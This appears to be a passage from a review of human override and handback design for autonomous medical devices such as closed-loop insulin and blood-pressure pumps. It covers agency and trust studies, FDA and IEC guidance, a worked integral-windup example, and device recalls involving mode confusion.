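Psychologists often call the sense of control a "sense of agency". They have studied it in automated tasks mostly by varying how much of the work the person does.

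Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people with no particular flying expertise steer a simulated aircraft around other traffic. The computer spotted the conflict at every level of automation. At the lowest level, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched.

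After each block of trials, participants rated their sense of agency, meaning how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. After each trial, they also estimated the delay between the command and the message reporting the result. People tend to perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Agency fell on both measures with each increase in automation, though the delay estimates showed no significant effect at the shortest actual delay, three quarters of a second.

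A confirm button may therefore add little to the feeling of control. People who only pressed the button felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than people who had chosen the heading, even though nothing happened until they pressed it. Those who only watched had no way to intervene, so the experiment can't show whether an override they didn't use would have made them feel more in control.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) found more favourable results in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. Sixty people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar, while the computer secretly removed part of their error. At 90% automation, for example, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off target appeared only 10 pixels off. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the cursor.

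When automation removed a third of the error, people felt more in control than with no help. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from the no-help level at 66% to 90% automation, and fell below it only at 95% and 100%. Ueda and colleagues think people compare what they see with what they expected their own movements to produce, so they take credit for a somewhat better result, but not when the cursor moves far more accurately than they could have moved it themselves.

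Participants didn't know about the automation, but that may not fully explain the result. Ueda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which help increased the sense of agency even when people knew about it. A bigger problem for applying the result to hospitals is that participants moved the joystick constantly, because the cursor disappeared if they paused for more than a second. A nurse may leave a pump alone for an hour. The experiment shows that people can lose most of their influence over a result without noticing, but it doesn't show that a pump could take over 90% of the work and leave the nurse feeling in charge.

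Having more options also seems to increase the sense of control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which people felt the strongest agency when they had the most options and the weakest when they had only one. An override adds an option, so this finding gives some reason to expect that it would help. However, the participants were choosing among their options, while clinicians may go weeks without using an override.

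Information can also raise the feeling of control. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), people went left or right to avoid a cloud of moving dots, and a computer made the choice for them on half of the trials. One version of the computer displayed a confidence score from 0 to 100, and another didn't. Judging by their estimates of time delays, the 34 people in the analysis had a stronger sense of agency when they saw the score, although it gave them no extra power over the computer's choices. A pump that displays a confidence score for a dose might reassure a nurse in the same way, which would be welcome if the score were accurate but dangerous otherwise.

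### Trust, self-confidence and switching to manual

Lee and Moray (1994), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied how people's feelings about a system affect whether they take over, rather than whether an override changes those feelings. Their operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch parts of it between automatic and manual control.

Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis of the same title reports four experiments with the plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand, and Lee compared these ratings with how they divided the work between themselves and the machine. In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which it happened. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to the choice between manual and automatic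 control. A statistical model that followed both ratings over time and allowed for each operator's personal leaning accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment gave a similar result with different faults and linked those personal leanings to the operators' general attitudes to automation.

Two nurses who trust a pump equally may treat it differently. The one who is good at adjusting insulin by hand may switch to manual at the first doubt, while the other may leave a suspect pump running for fear of doing worse by hand. If automation erodes nurses' manual skills, it could lower their confidence in themselves and so reduce overrides, without increasing their trust in the pump.

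In the fourth experiment, operators checked the automation more often when they didn't trust it. So if an override makes staff trust a pump more without making the pump more reliable, they may check it less. Manual control was always available in the plant, so Lee's experiments can't show whether having it increased trust.

### Living with a closed-loop insulin system

People with diabetes have used real closed-loop devices for months, and some have described how their trust developed. In *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019) interviewed 24 people in the UK before they started using a hybrid closed-loop system and again three months later. Ten were adults with diabetes, five teenagers and nine parents of children with diabetes. The system recalculated the insulin rate every ten minutes, but users still gave doses for meals and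 could disconnect or override the system.

Before using the system, participants expected to watch it closely and step in whenever they had doubts. One parent, thinking of the "deadly insulin" the device would deliver, planned not to let the child out of sight. Most participants did treat the first several weeks as a trial period. One adult looked at the graphs about every five minutes in the first week, and less often after that. Participants came to trust the system because they saw it make sensible decisions and respond faster than they could.

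In hindsight, some of the early overriding seemed to do harm. The algorithm learned how much insulin the person needed from the previous few days, so extra doses or snacks could distort its estimate. One parent, who had kept interfering for fear that the child's blood sugar was dropping too low, found that control became "a lot better" after they stopped. Several people said they trusted the system only after they understood how it learned, because they could then see why an unusual day disrupted it.

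The override may have helped by making it bearable for participants to leave the device on while they were still unsure. But all of them could override it, so there was no comparison group without an override. They also had training, regular contact with staff and a 24-hour helpline, any of which could have reassured them.

Even with trust in the system, most people didn't hand over control completely. They had expected to leave control to the system, but only a minority did, and the rest preferred to work with it. When one adult ate a cream cake without entering it, for instance, they gave a correcting dose, knowing that the system would take that insulin into account. This avoids the problem of the nurse with a separate syringe, who gives an extra dose that the pump can't account for. Others wanted to tell the device in advance about a busy day or hard exercise.

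Over time, these users overrode the system less out of distrust and more because they had information it lacked. Clinicians might change in the same way, but they would have less opportunity. A parent watches one child and one device for months, while an intensive-care nurse may have a different patient, with a different response to insulin, on the next shift. The interviewees were also unusually motivated trial volunteers. All had used insulin pumps or had a child who did, and some had tried a closed-loop system before.

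### Confirming, undoing or leaving it to the system

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared different amounts of user control in a home prototype that recognised medicines, gave reminders and recorded what the user had taken. In one version, the user confirmed each entry before the system saved it. In another, the system saved the entry automatically and offered an undo button. The fully automatic version offered neither. Nobody took real medicine, and the system chose no treatment, so it was not an autonomous medical device.

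Of 53 people who returned questionnaires, 32 tried all three versions, and 27 of those answered enough questions to be scored on the trust and control scales. The scores below are averages out of 5.

| Version | Trust and reliance | Autonomy and control | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm first | 3.86 | 3.86 | 12 of 32 |
| Automatic with undo | 4.00 | 4.01 | 17 of 32 |
| Fully automatic | 3.72 | 3.14 | 3 of 32 |

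The version with undo scored significantly higher on trust than the fully automatic one, but only by about a quarter of a point. The gap in perceived control was much larger. Part of that gap comes from the questionnaire itself, because the control scale includes items on whether people can confirm decisions and easily "undo or override system actions". A version without those functions is bound to score badly, regardless of how people feel about it.

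The fully automatic version also started recognising the medicine by itself, whereas users started the process in the other two versions, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the missing undo button alone. Undoing an entry only corrects the record, even if someone has already swallowed the pill.

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to use the same treatment device with or without an override. An experiment could do this with a simulated pump that behaves identically for both groups and sometimes fails. Without failures, researchers could not tell whether clinicians' trust was calibrated. They would also have to measure trust, felt control and successful takeovers separately, since an override might well increase trust and felt control without affecting how often takeovers succeed.

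You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults, and not all of them wanted more control. Five preferred the fully automatic version, three liked the undo button and three wanted to confirm everything. Some of those who chose full automation had poor memory or found small buttons hard to use, so each request to confirm was another chance to make a mistake. Several still wanted the system to ask them about unusual events, such as a possible wrong medicine or a change of dose. A nurse with several alarms sounding might also want a pump to make routine changes automatically and request confirmation only for unusual ones.

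## How does control pass from the device to the clinician and back?

In a takeover, control passes from the device to the clinician, and in a handback it returns to the device. Either may take only the press of a button, but the clinician also needs to find out what the device has been doing, and the device later needs data on what the clinician did. Without that data, a handback can immediately more than double a drug's infusion rate, even when the sensor and pump work properly and the clinician has acted correctly.

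FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices covers both transitions. It consists of recommendations, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

### What starts a takeover

Sometimes a clinician decides to take over even though the device hasn't malfunctioned. The FDA recommends training users to leave automatic mode when the treatment isn't what they expected or doesn't suit the patient's situation. With some implants, the patient can also take over. Marks and colleagues describe the RNS System, which detects the start of a seizure and stimulates the brain to interrupt it. Holding a magnet within an inch of the implant suspends treatment, unless the clinician has disabled that function.

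A takeover can also start when the device detects a fault, such as a disconnected sensor or a lost connection between components. Some faults are harder to recognise because the sensor still produces readings. Marks and colleagues suggest "trust checks", which regularly test whether the system still behaves as its designers assumed. One of their examples is a spinal-cord stimulator that measures how strongly the nerves respond to each pulse. Theft detectors and induction cooktops can disturb that measurement. A negative response is physically impossible, so the designer has to decide in advance what the device does if it records one.

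A device may also reach a limit while working properly. FDA recommends that a pump notify the user if it has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected and the patient still isn't on target. Other devices stop by themselves. For example, the RNS System gives at most five treatments in a row for one seizure event, then waits until that event has ended and a new one begins.

FDA defines "exit criteria" as the information a device gives the user when an automatic mode is ending. Marks and colleagues use the same term for the evidence that makes the device leave that mode. A designer has to specify both, and a reader comparing two manuals should check which meaning each manual uses.

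### What the device does at that moment

Suppose a pump is giving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 6 micrograms a minute, and the cable from the pressure sensor comes loose. The controller no longer has a blood pressure reading. The pump could stop, hold the last rate or switch to a preset rate.

Stopping is the easiest to understand, but it is dangerous for this patient. Sriram and colleagues report a mean half-life of about 2.4 minutes for norepinephrine, so roughly three quarters of the drug would be gone five minutes after the device stopped. Stopping makes more sense for the RNS System, which suspends treatment when its battery is too low, when it has an unrecoverable internal error, or when electrical surgical tools interfere with it. A patient with epilepsy loses some protection against seizures, but probably has time to reach a clinic.

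Holding the last rate keeps the patient's treatment steady, but that rate may be wrong. If staff lower the bed and leave the pressure sensor on its pole, the readings come out too low and the controller raises the drug rate. If the system detects a fault ten minutes later, it will hold the pump at a rate based on ten minutes of bad readings. Marks and colleagues mention returning to the "last known good state" instead. That works well when a cable comes loose at a definite moment, but if a sensor drifts slowly, nobody can tell when its readings stopped being accurate.

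A preset rate avoids depending on recent readings. In FDA's example, a drug-delivery device with a disconnected sensor notifies the user and continues at a predetermined level. Sriram and colleagues propose a similar "safe mode" for blood pressure, with a fixed infusion rate inside set limits and loud alarms. But a rate chosen in advance may not suit the patient an hour later. A preset of 3 micrograms a minute would halve this patient's dose. Letting the clinician set the fallback rate for each patient would help, as long as someone remembers to update it.

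None of these options responds to changes in the patient, so a fallback mode only gives the clinician time to take over. How much time depends on the drug and on how ill the patient is.

The same choice arises when the clinician starts the takeover. Pressing "manual" might keep the pump running at 6 until somebody enters another rate, or it might stop the infusion. Either design can be reasonable, but a clinician who expects the infusion to continue may leave a patient untreated if it stops. Accidents have happened because staff misunderstood which mode a machine was in.

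### Time to react

FDA recommends that a fallback mode not impede the user's ability to take over safely. A pump that made a nurse clear a series of error messages before it accepted a manual rate would not meet this recommendation. If the fallback depends on a person, designers should also consider how long that person takes to react, whether they can reach the necessary controls, and what training they need. Designers have to compare these factors with the time available before the patient is in danger.

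The nurse may be in another room when a pump's alarm sounds. Sriram and colleagues note that someone has to be close enough to notice the alarm, because today's pumps don't routinely alert staff by text or phone. The nurse then has to walk to the bed, read the screen, look at the patient and choose a rate.

Choosing the right infusion rate can take much longer than reaching the bed. In a study that Sriram and colleagues cite, intensive-care nurses followed detailed instructions to adjust norepinephrine every minute or two, yet they needed a median of 32 minutes to reach their goals, and a quarter needed more than an hour. The study didn't measure takeovers, and a patient whose blood pressure was on target just before a takeover may be easier to manage. But designers who assume that a clinician will have the patient's blood pressure under control within five minutes need evidence for that.

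If the instructions tell the user to recognise a developing danger and intervene, FDA asks the manufacturer to submit test results showing that relying on the user is an adequate safeguard. Simulated tests may not be enough, because participants expect something to go wrong. FDA therefore suggests testing some devices in actual use and collecting data during clinical studies on how users respond when faults occur and the device enters fallback mode.

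The guidance also recommends that trainees experience complacency, missed alarms and loss of situation awareness during practice. It seems plausible that a nurse who has trusted a simulated pump for too long would be more careful with a real one, but the guidance gives no figures on how well such training works or how long its effect lasts.

### What the clinician needs to know

When a device turns off automatic control, the clinician needs more than an alarm and the words "automatic control off" to continue the treatment. The FDA recommends that the device show the reason for the switch, the current mode, how to resolve the problem, how much drug it delivered in automatic mode and the history of the patient's vital signs.

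If the pressure cable comes loose, the screen might show that the sensor disconnected at 14:02, that the pump is now fixed at 6 micrograms a minute, and that an hour earlier the rate was 3 micrograms a minute. The earlier rate could matter most, because a clinician who sees only a steady pressure can miss that the dose has doubled.

Marks and colleagues describe a display for the spinal-cord stimulator that shows the user, usually a clinician, the raw nerve signal, the estimated response, the target and the stimulation current in real time. If the response takes several seconds to return to target after the patient moves, or swings back and forth around it, the settings are wrong. Anyone who had watched this display for a while would be better prepared to take over and to judge whether the loop was fit to resume.

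When a clinician takes over one control loop, others may keep running automatically. The FDA gives the example of a device that controls depth of anaesthesia with one drug and blood pressure with another, and recommends that designers work out how each loop affects the other. Suppose an anaesthetist takes manual control of the anaesthetic and increases the dose. Blood pressure tends to fall, and the second loop, still automatic, responds by giving more of the blood pressure drug. The anaesthetist needs to know that this loop is still running, or the steady blood pressure will hide a side effect of the manual dose.

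### Before the device resumes

The FDA uses the term "entrance criteria" for the information a device needs before it starts an automatic mode. This information comes from the user, other equipment and the device itself. For the pressure controller, it could include confirmation that the sensor works, the drug concentration is right and the target still suits the patient.

If a person has been giving the treatment, the device should also prompt the user to enter what was given, so that it stays within its safety limits when it resumes. In FDA's example, the device therefore needs a response from the user before it resumes after a fault, even if the fault has cleared.

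Some nerve stimulators resume treatment automatically. The RNS System restarts treatment as soon as the patient takes the magnet away, and Marks and colleagues describe fallback modes that end when the device's logs show that the problem has gone and the entrance criteria are met. Automatic resumption is easier to justify for electrical stimulation than for drugs. A stimulator can change its output from one pulse to the next, although the effects on the disease may take much longer to appear. A drug given during the takeover may still be in the patient's body when the pump restarts.

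Designers must also decide how long a signal has to stay good before automatic control returns. If the device accepts ten seconds of good signal, a loose sensor could make control pass back and forth several times a minute, with an alarm each time. Waiting several minutes would prevent this but would leave the patient on a fixed rate for longer. Marks and colleagues let the designer choose both the duration and the target the device uses when it resumes. The old target is the obvious default, but the clinician may have taken over because of it.

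### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not clinical. A controller sets the rate of a drug that raises blood pressure, in micrograms a minute, by adding two parts:

rate = 0.2 × error + integral term

The error is how far the pressure is below target, in mmHg. The integral term is a running total that grows each minute by 0.02 times the error. The controller has no third term for the speed of change, and Sriram and colleagues also set that term to zero when they tested norepinephrine in a pig.

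At the start, the patient is on target at 6 micrograms a minute. The error is zero, so all 6 micrograms come from the integral term. In effect, this term records how much drug the patient needs to stay on target.

A clinician now takes over and sets the rate to 4. For ten minutes the pressure is 10 mmHg below target. If the integral term keeps running, it grows by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 each minute, from 6 to 8. At handback the controller adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 and sets the rate to 10. The controller could instead reset the integral term to 2 at handback.

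| At handback | Integral term keeps running | Integral term reset |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's rate | 4 | 4 |
| Part due to the present error | 2 | 2 |
| Integral term | 8 | 2 |
| Controller's first rate | 10 | 4 |

The jump happens because the integral term makes sense only while the pump delivers what the controller calculates. Normally, if the pressure stays low while the pump gives more and more drug, the patient needs still more. During the takeover, the pump gave 4 whatever the controller calculated. The low pressure showed that 4 was too little, but the integral term grew as if 6 and then 7 had also been too little. Engineers call this integral windup. It can also happen without a takeover, when a pump is stuck at its upper limit and the integral term keeps growing.

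Freezing the integral term at 6 during the takeover would reduce the jump, but the controller would still resume at 8, above the clinician's rate of 4. To avoid any jump, the designer sets the integral term to the clinician's rate minus the part due to the present error, 4 − 2 = 2, so that the two parts add up to the clinician's rate. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The rate then rises by 0.2 in the first minute, and more slowly as the pressure recovers.

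How much harm the jump would do depends on how fast the drug works. The cut from 6 to 4 lowered the pressure by 10 mmHg, or 5 mmHg for each microgram a minute. If that ratio holds, a steady rate of 10 would take the pressure 20 mmHg above target. The controller would cut the rate once it measured the rise, but with Felippe and colleagues' lag of three to five minutes for norepinephrine, the pump could give far too much before then.

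The reset also has a drawback. On the same assumption, the pressure would still be 5 mmHg below target about 14 minutes after handback. A clinician can avoid most of this delay by manually bringing the pressure back to target before handback. The error is then close to zero, so the integral term takes over the manual rate and the controller continues from a rate that already holds the pressure at target.

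Neither method preserves the clinician's decision, because the controller will gradually return to about 6 if the target is unchanged. If the clinician chose 4 because a lower pressure was better for this patient, they have to lower the target before handing back control.

The FDA recommends that the controller meet its performance specifications when it switches between treatment modes. It doesn't prescribe a specific reset, so the manufacturer has to work out and test the calculation.

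### Insulin given by hand

When an insulin pump resumes control, its controller may have no record of insulin already in the patient's body. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a nurse pauses a pump because its line is blocked and injects 6 units under the skin, where insulin acts for hours. Half an hour later the line is working and the nurse hands back control. The patient's blood sugar is still high because most of the injection hasn't acted yet.

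The pump allows at most 8 units of delivered insulin to be waiting to act in the body. Its records show 1 unit waiting, so it can give 7 more. But the records leave out 5 units from the injection that have yet to act. If the pump gave all 7, the patient would have 13 units waiting to act, while the records would show 8. Blood sugar could fall dangerously low an hour or two later, when nobody was thinking about the blocked line any more.

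If the nurse enters the injection, the pump counts 6 units as outstanding and can give only 2 more. Resetting the integral term alone would have made the pump resume gently, but the high readings would have kept pushing the rate up before the injected insulin had taken full effect.

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), the first edition of the international standard on closed-loop controllers, notes that the operator may know about disturbances that the controller can't predict. The injection is one such disturbance, and the prompt that FDA recommends is a way to let the controller allow for it.

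The prompt only works if the person at the screen can answer it. A nurse who starts a shift during the takeover may not know about the injection. The answer must include the time as well as the dose, because 6 units given three hours ago matter much less than 6 units given just now. A pump could read both from the electronic drug chart, if staff have already recorded them there.

The drug determines how much a forgotten dose matters. Sriram and colleagues waited ten minutes between norepinephrine trials in pigs. That is about four half-lives, which leaves around 6% of the drug, so a forgotten norepinephrine dose soon becomes irrelevant. But a forgotten insulin injection can distort treatment for hours.

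A hospital pump that learns from its patient could also treat a period of manual control as evidence about the patient, unless its designers exclude that period or record it separately. Users in Lawton and colleagues' study found a similar problem with extra doses and snacks. FDA's guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning in these devices, and the agency asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with it directly.

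### Keeping a record

FDA recommends that devices log every change of mode, including each entry into fallback, as well as the number of clinician interventions and everything users enter on the interface. The log is meant to let investigators find the cause if the system fails or a patient is harmed. The instructions should also state who can access the log.

A count of takeovers is hard to interpret by itself, since twenty in a week could result from a bad controller, an anxious nurse or a loose cable. If the log also contains the sensor readings and drug rates around each takeover, someone can check whether the patient was drifting off target and what happened afterwards. The log would still lack the clinician's reason for taking over, and any injection from a separate syringe, unless someone entered them.

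Storage can also limit what a clinician is able to review, at least in an implant. According to Marks and colleagues, the RNS System keeps hourly event counts for 28 days but time-stamped records of individual events for only one or two days. A patient who wants a clinician to look at a particular episode has to transfer the data soon afterwards.

### The international standard

FDA refers manufacturers to a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for much of the engineering detail. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), usually called IEC 60601-1-10, sets requirements for developing controllers that adjust treatment according to a measurement from the patient. The current edition, 1.2, combines the 2007 text with amendments from 2013 and 2020.

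The standard is stricter in form than the guidance, using "shall" for anything a manufacturer must do to comply and "should" for advice. It sets requirements for usability, alarms, logging variables, handling disturbances, and testing the finished system. FDA uses the standard's definition of fallback mode and recommends following its clause on that mode. According to Marks and colleagues, the standard also requires an interface that communicates the system's "current state, mode, and intent" in a way that fits the operator's understanding of the system.

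The standard covers adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simple formulas, and it has a clause on systems that spread the control loop over several pieces of equipment. If a standard for a particular type of device conflicts with it, the device-specific standard takes priority. Under the 2020 amendment, manufacturers must write a specification of how the device is to be used and include a summary in the instructions, according to iTeh's *EN 60601-1-10:2008/A2:2021* (2021), a catalogue entry for the European version.

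Khodaei and colleagues report that the United States, Canada and the European Union had all recognised versions of the standard by 2019. IEC marked the standard for revision in January 2026, and one of its working groups has prepared a draft of the second edition. Edition 1.2 applies until the second edition is published.

### When to override a blood-pressure controller

A clinician who takes over from the device has to catch up with the treatment, can't adjust the drug as often as the device did, and must eventually hand back control safely. In animal tests, Sriram and colleagues used a controller that recalculated the drug rate every five seconds. No nurse can adjust the rate that often, so there should be a good reason to switch the controller off.

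Sriram and colleagues include a power loss and a warning of a failed component among the reasons for a clinician to take over. These take little judgement, because the device has stopped working or is about to. They call another reason, a missed target, "more subjective", and compare taking over then to a familiar practice with ventilators. When a ventilated patient gets worse and the cause is unclear, staff may disconnect the machine and ventilate by hand, which reduces the risk of overlooking a fault in the machine.

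Wrong readings belong on the list too, because they may trigger no warning and the controller may appear to be on target. Sriram and colleagues say that clinicians are often the only safeguard, because they can notice that a patient looks well while the monitor shows a critical pressure, or the reverse. They cite a study of heart and vascular surgery in which 30.7% of patients had a type of signal distortion that overstated systolic (upper) pressure by 28.5 mmHg on average. A controller that used systolic pressure could give these patients far too little of a drug meant to raise blood pressure. Sriram and colleagues' own controller uses mean pressure, which this distortion affects less.

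Outright equipment failure appears to be much rarer. Of 10,518 incidents in a voluntary anaesthesia database, 27 involved the equipment for measuring pressure inside an artery, and in six of those the sensor was at the wrong height. Voluntary reports miss many incidents, probably including most of those that nobody noticed. A clinician who suspects a false reading can check it roughly with a cuff on the arm. If the reading is wrong, changing the target won't help, because the controller would still be using the bad data. The clinician has to switch to manual control until someone corrects the sensor.

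A missed target is harder to deal with, as one pig's case shows. The controller gave it norepinephrine during major surgery, but its blood pressure never settled and was within 5 mmHg of the target only 57% of the time after first reaching the target range. Sriram and colleagues think the pig was probably in shock from blood loss, which is best treated with a transfusion. They had also capped the infusion rate for safety, and raised the cap for the next trial whenever the controller had reached it.

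If a controller on a ward is giving a drug at its maximum rate and the patient's blood pressure is still low, staff should look for bleeding. Giving more of the same drug, whether by hand or by raising the limit, could delay the right treatment. The clinician needs to override the choice of treatment, but it may be worth leaving the controller on until blood for transfusion arrives.

These conditions are proposed for a system that has not yet treated a patient, although other blood-pressure controllers have reached clinical trials. Sriram and colleagues expect staff to be close by, since the patients would be critically ill. But they also imagine using such a system in ambulances, at Antarctic stations and on long space missions, where staff may be few or less trained. The reasons for overriding would be the same there, but a fallback mode might have to keep the patient safe for much longer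 before anyone could take over.

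## How can the design of an override confuse staff and disrupt care?

The English hospital staff who discussed an imaginary insulin pump expected a manual override to prevent confusion. An override can do that if the machine shows what has gone wrong and gives staff an obvious way to continue. *Problems with Automated Anesthesia Machine Checkout*, a report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, describes an anaesthesia machine with a leaking hose. When the ventilator came on, the machine sounded an alarm, identified the valve to check and switched to manual mode, so staff could ventilate the patient by hand. Some Dräger Atlan anaesthesia machines have a manufacturing defect that can stop the ventilator during an operation. According to the trade magazine 24x7 (2026), the screen then shows "Ventilator error!!!" and manual ventilation still works. The FDA had received no reports of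 injuries by 6 May 2026.

An override is of limited use in an emergency if staff have to search for it. In an incident report that APSF published, a loud buzzer went off on a different anaesthesia machine while staff were preparing an eight-year-old for surgery. They had to walk round the machine to trace the noise to a red ventilator bypass button below the power switch. Pressing it silenced the buzzer and lit up the "Ventilator Override" button.

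Many of the best-documented problems involve pumps and ventilators that don't choose treatment by themselves. These problems are good evidence about controls and displays, but less direct evidence about autonomous devices.

### Who is in charge, the device or a person?

Mode confusion is a user's false belief about which operating state a device is in. It is especially dangerous when a nurse believes a pump is adjusting the insulin but it is running at a fixed rate, because neither the nurse nor the pump is then controlling the patient's blood sugar.

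In March 2026, Beta Bionics began recalling 1,080 iLet insulin pumps because of a software problem with one type of glucose sensor. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), a reading could arrive late and the pump could then switch to dosing without the sensor. It still gave background insulin and any meal doses the user requested, but unless the user entered a blood sugar value by hand, it no longer corrected high blood sugar or reduced or suspended insulin when blood sugar was low. Someone who sees that the pump is still giving insulin could easily assume that it is still making these corrections. FDA lists severe high and low blood sugar as possible results but doesn't say how many injuries occurred or what the screen showed, so it isn't clear how many users were misled.

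Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) describes a related fault in the MiniMed 780G insulin pump. The pump sometimes asks the user for a blood sugar value from a meter to check how well the system is working. If the sensor reads above 400 or below 50 mg/dL (about 22 and 2.8 millimoles per litre), the check may not happen. The pump then either keeps dosing on the unchecked reading or exits to manual mode. Medtronic had received no complaints about this by 5 February 2026. It told affected users to put the pump into manual mode and rely on a meter until they could update the software. In this case the override does what the hospital staff expected, and the user loses automatic control but knows they are in charge.

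Names can cause confusion too. *Protocol for Usability Testing and Validation of the ISO Draft International Standard* compares the terms on different ventilators. A mode that adjusts the pressure from breath to breath to deliver a set volume is called Volume Control Plus on one ventilator and Pressure Control Ventilation – Volume Guaranteed on another. A nurse who works with both could take the two names for different treatments. Incubators for newborns have an Air mode and a Skin mode, and *Applying Human Factors Engineering Methods for Risk Assessment of a Neonatal Incubator* warns that choosing the wrong one may overheat the baby.

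Users may also underestimate how much trouble a menu gives them. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, watched 12 nurses use a pump in a simulated intensive-care unit and recorded 79 difficult operations, 9 near misses and 36 failures. Eleven of the difficulties were in reaching the infusion mode setting. Thirteen of the failures came from fitting the clamp and handle and fixing the pump to its stand, rather than from programming. Yet the nurses generally found the pump easy to use and thought programming errors unlikely, so a hospital that judged it by their ratings would have missed many of these problems.

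Standard names and physical controls are two remedies. The ventilator protocol describes an experiment to test whether standard names reduce errors on unfamiliar machines, but it contains no results. *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the usability of transport ventilators*, an eye-tracking study from January 2026, found that confusing layouts on four ventilators could delay tasks or make them fail. It recommends clearly labelled physical keys for safety functions such as the oxygen setting and alarm limits. The study compared existing machines, so it can't show how much a redesigned one would help.

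### Two people acting on one patient

In a scenario from the University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, a nurse realises that an intensive-care patient will probably need insulin that nobody has prescribed. The nurse finds the doctor, who gives a spoken order and will write the prescription later. The autonomous pump requires an electronic order but accepts a manual override, so the infusion can start. The system then sends the doctor reminders to complete the order.

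This override suits the way people already work. Sujan and colleagues found that nurses sometimes give a drug without a prescription and ask the doctor for one afterwards, depending on how risky the drug is, how urgently it is needed and whether the doctor is available. This breaks the protocol but helps the unit run smoothly. A pump that would not start could delay insulin or lead staff to use a workaround that nobody had checked for safety.

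It also means that two people are directing one infusion. Suppose the doctor answers the reminder two hours later, sees that blood sugar has fallen, and enters a more cautious order than the spoken one. If the pump switches to the new order without alerting the nurse, the nurse may think the original still applies. If the pump keeps the original settings, the doctor may think the change has taken effect. The scenario also leaves open what the pump should do if the doctor never answers. Continuing the infusion indefinitely would make the written order pointless, but stopping it could deprive the patient of insulin.

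A children's hospital had a similar problem with insulin pumps that patients brought from home. *Home Insulin Pump Use in Hospitalized Children With Type 1 Diabetes* reports that a capable caregiver had to be present to operate the pump, unless the patient was an adult able to operate it alone. Nurses had no training on any home pump, but trained nurses gave every dose on the hospital's own pumps. The hospital kept all pumps in manual mode, which stops a pump from countering a nurse's dose, but a nurse and a parent could still each treat the same high reading.

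The hospital's rules about who operates which pump are one remedy. On an autonomous pump, the screen could also show who last changed the treatment, when and on whose order, and prompt the nurse to acknowledge any change made from elsewhere. York's reminders address only the missing order, and nobody has tested them on a ward because the pump is hypothetical.

### Overrides that end silently or never end

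Clinicians use the HeartMate Touch, a tablet system, with an implanted pump that helps the heart move blood. FDA's *Abbott Recalls HeartMate Touch Communication System for Unintentional Pump Start and Stop* describes how a stop command stayed in the queue if someone disconnected the tablet while the command was running. No alarm or other sign alerted staff to the queued command. When they reconnected the tablet, even to a different controller, a stopped pump would start and a running pump would stop, which could cut off the patient's heart support.

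The recall began in January 2024, when eight injuries and no deaths had been reported. Abbott (2024) told customers that a newer version of the app did not have the problem. It also told users of the old version to wait for the stop sequence to finish before disconnecting anything. The newer app is the better remedy because it works even when someone unplugs a cable in a hurry.

Pausing a device can also affect how it works after the pause ends. Baxter's Novum IQ, a hospital infusion pump that staff programme by hand, could deliver too little fluid after a period in standby. A nurse who ends standby has good reason to think the full rate has resumed. MedTech Dive reports a shortfall of up to 50% and more than 34,500 affected pumps in the United States and Canada. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Baxter Novum IQ* (2025) lists device design as the cause.

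According to FDA, Baxter's interim remedy was to tell hospitals not to programme standby for more than two and a half hours at rates above 50 millilitres an hour, and to check patients frequently. This doesn't fix the fault, and it relies on staff remembering the limit.

A designer could instead cancel any command that a lost connection interrupts, and make the device announce when a pause ends. Automatic expiry needs more care, because insulin that a nurse paused for low blood sugar could restart while the patient's blood sugar is still low. Asking the nurse before resuming seems safer for insulin, while a short automatic limit on the pause may be safer for a drug that the patient can't do without. The recalls show why designers should settle this in advance, but they don't provide evidence for either choice.

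### Stop controls that stop needed treatment

Staff put a ventilator in standby while they confirm the settings before connecting a patient, or to suspend ventilation briefly. NHS England's *Ventilator left in standby mode* describes a patient who went into cardiac arrest shortly after being moved from a transport ventilator to a bedside one. The bedside ventilator was still in standby and was not ventilating the patient.

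Staff sometimes have to stop a treatment to change it. On the pump that Wan and colleagues tested, nurses had to pause the infusion and return to the main screen before they could choose another mode. Changing the mode and flow rate took 69 seconds on average. Pausing a norepinephrine infusion for that long would reduce the amount of the drug in the blood by more than a quarter. The infusion would probably be paused for only part of the task, but a patient in shock might still notice the change in blood pressure.

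Users of the MiniMed 780G may think treatment has restarted when it hasn't. Medtronic's notice describes a software error that stops all insulin and makes the pump restart. To resume delivery, the user has to clear the alarm and then complete prompts about the insulin reservoir and tubing, and may need spare parts. Somebody who only clears the alarm and goes back to sleep gets no insulin. By 5 February 2026, Medtronic had received 119 complaints about this error but no reports of serious harm.

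The software update meant to solve the problem introduced another. If the user was wearing a particular sensor during the update, a safety check could later shut the pump down permanently. Medtronic had received 141 complaints about this. One reported major harm, but Medtronic couldn't confirm that the fault had caused it.

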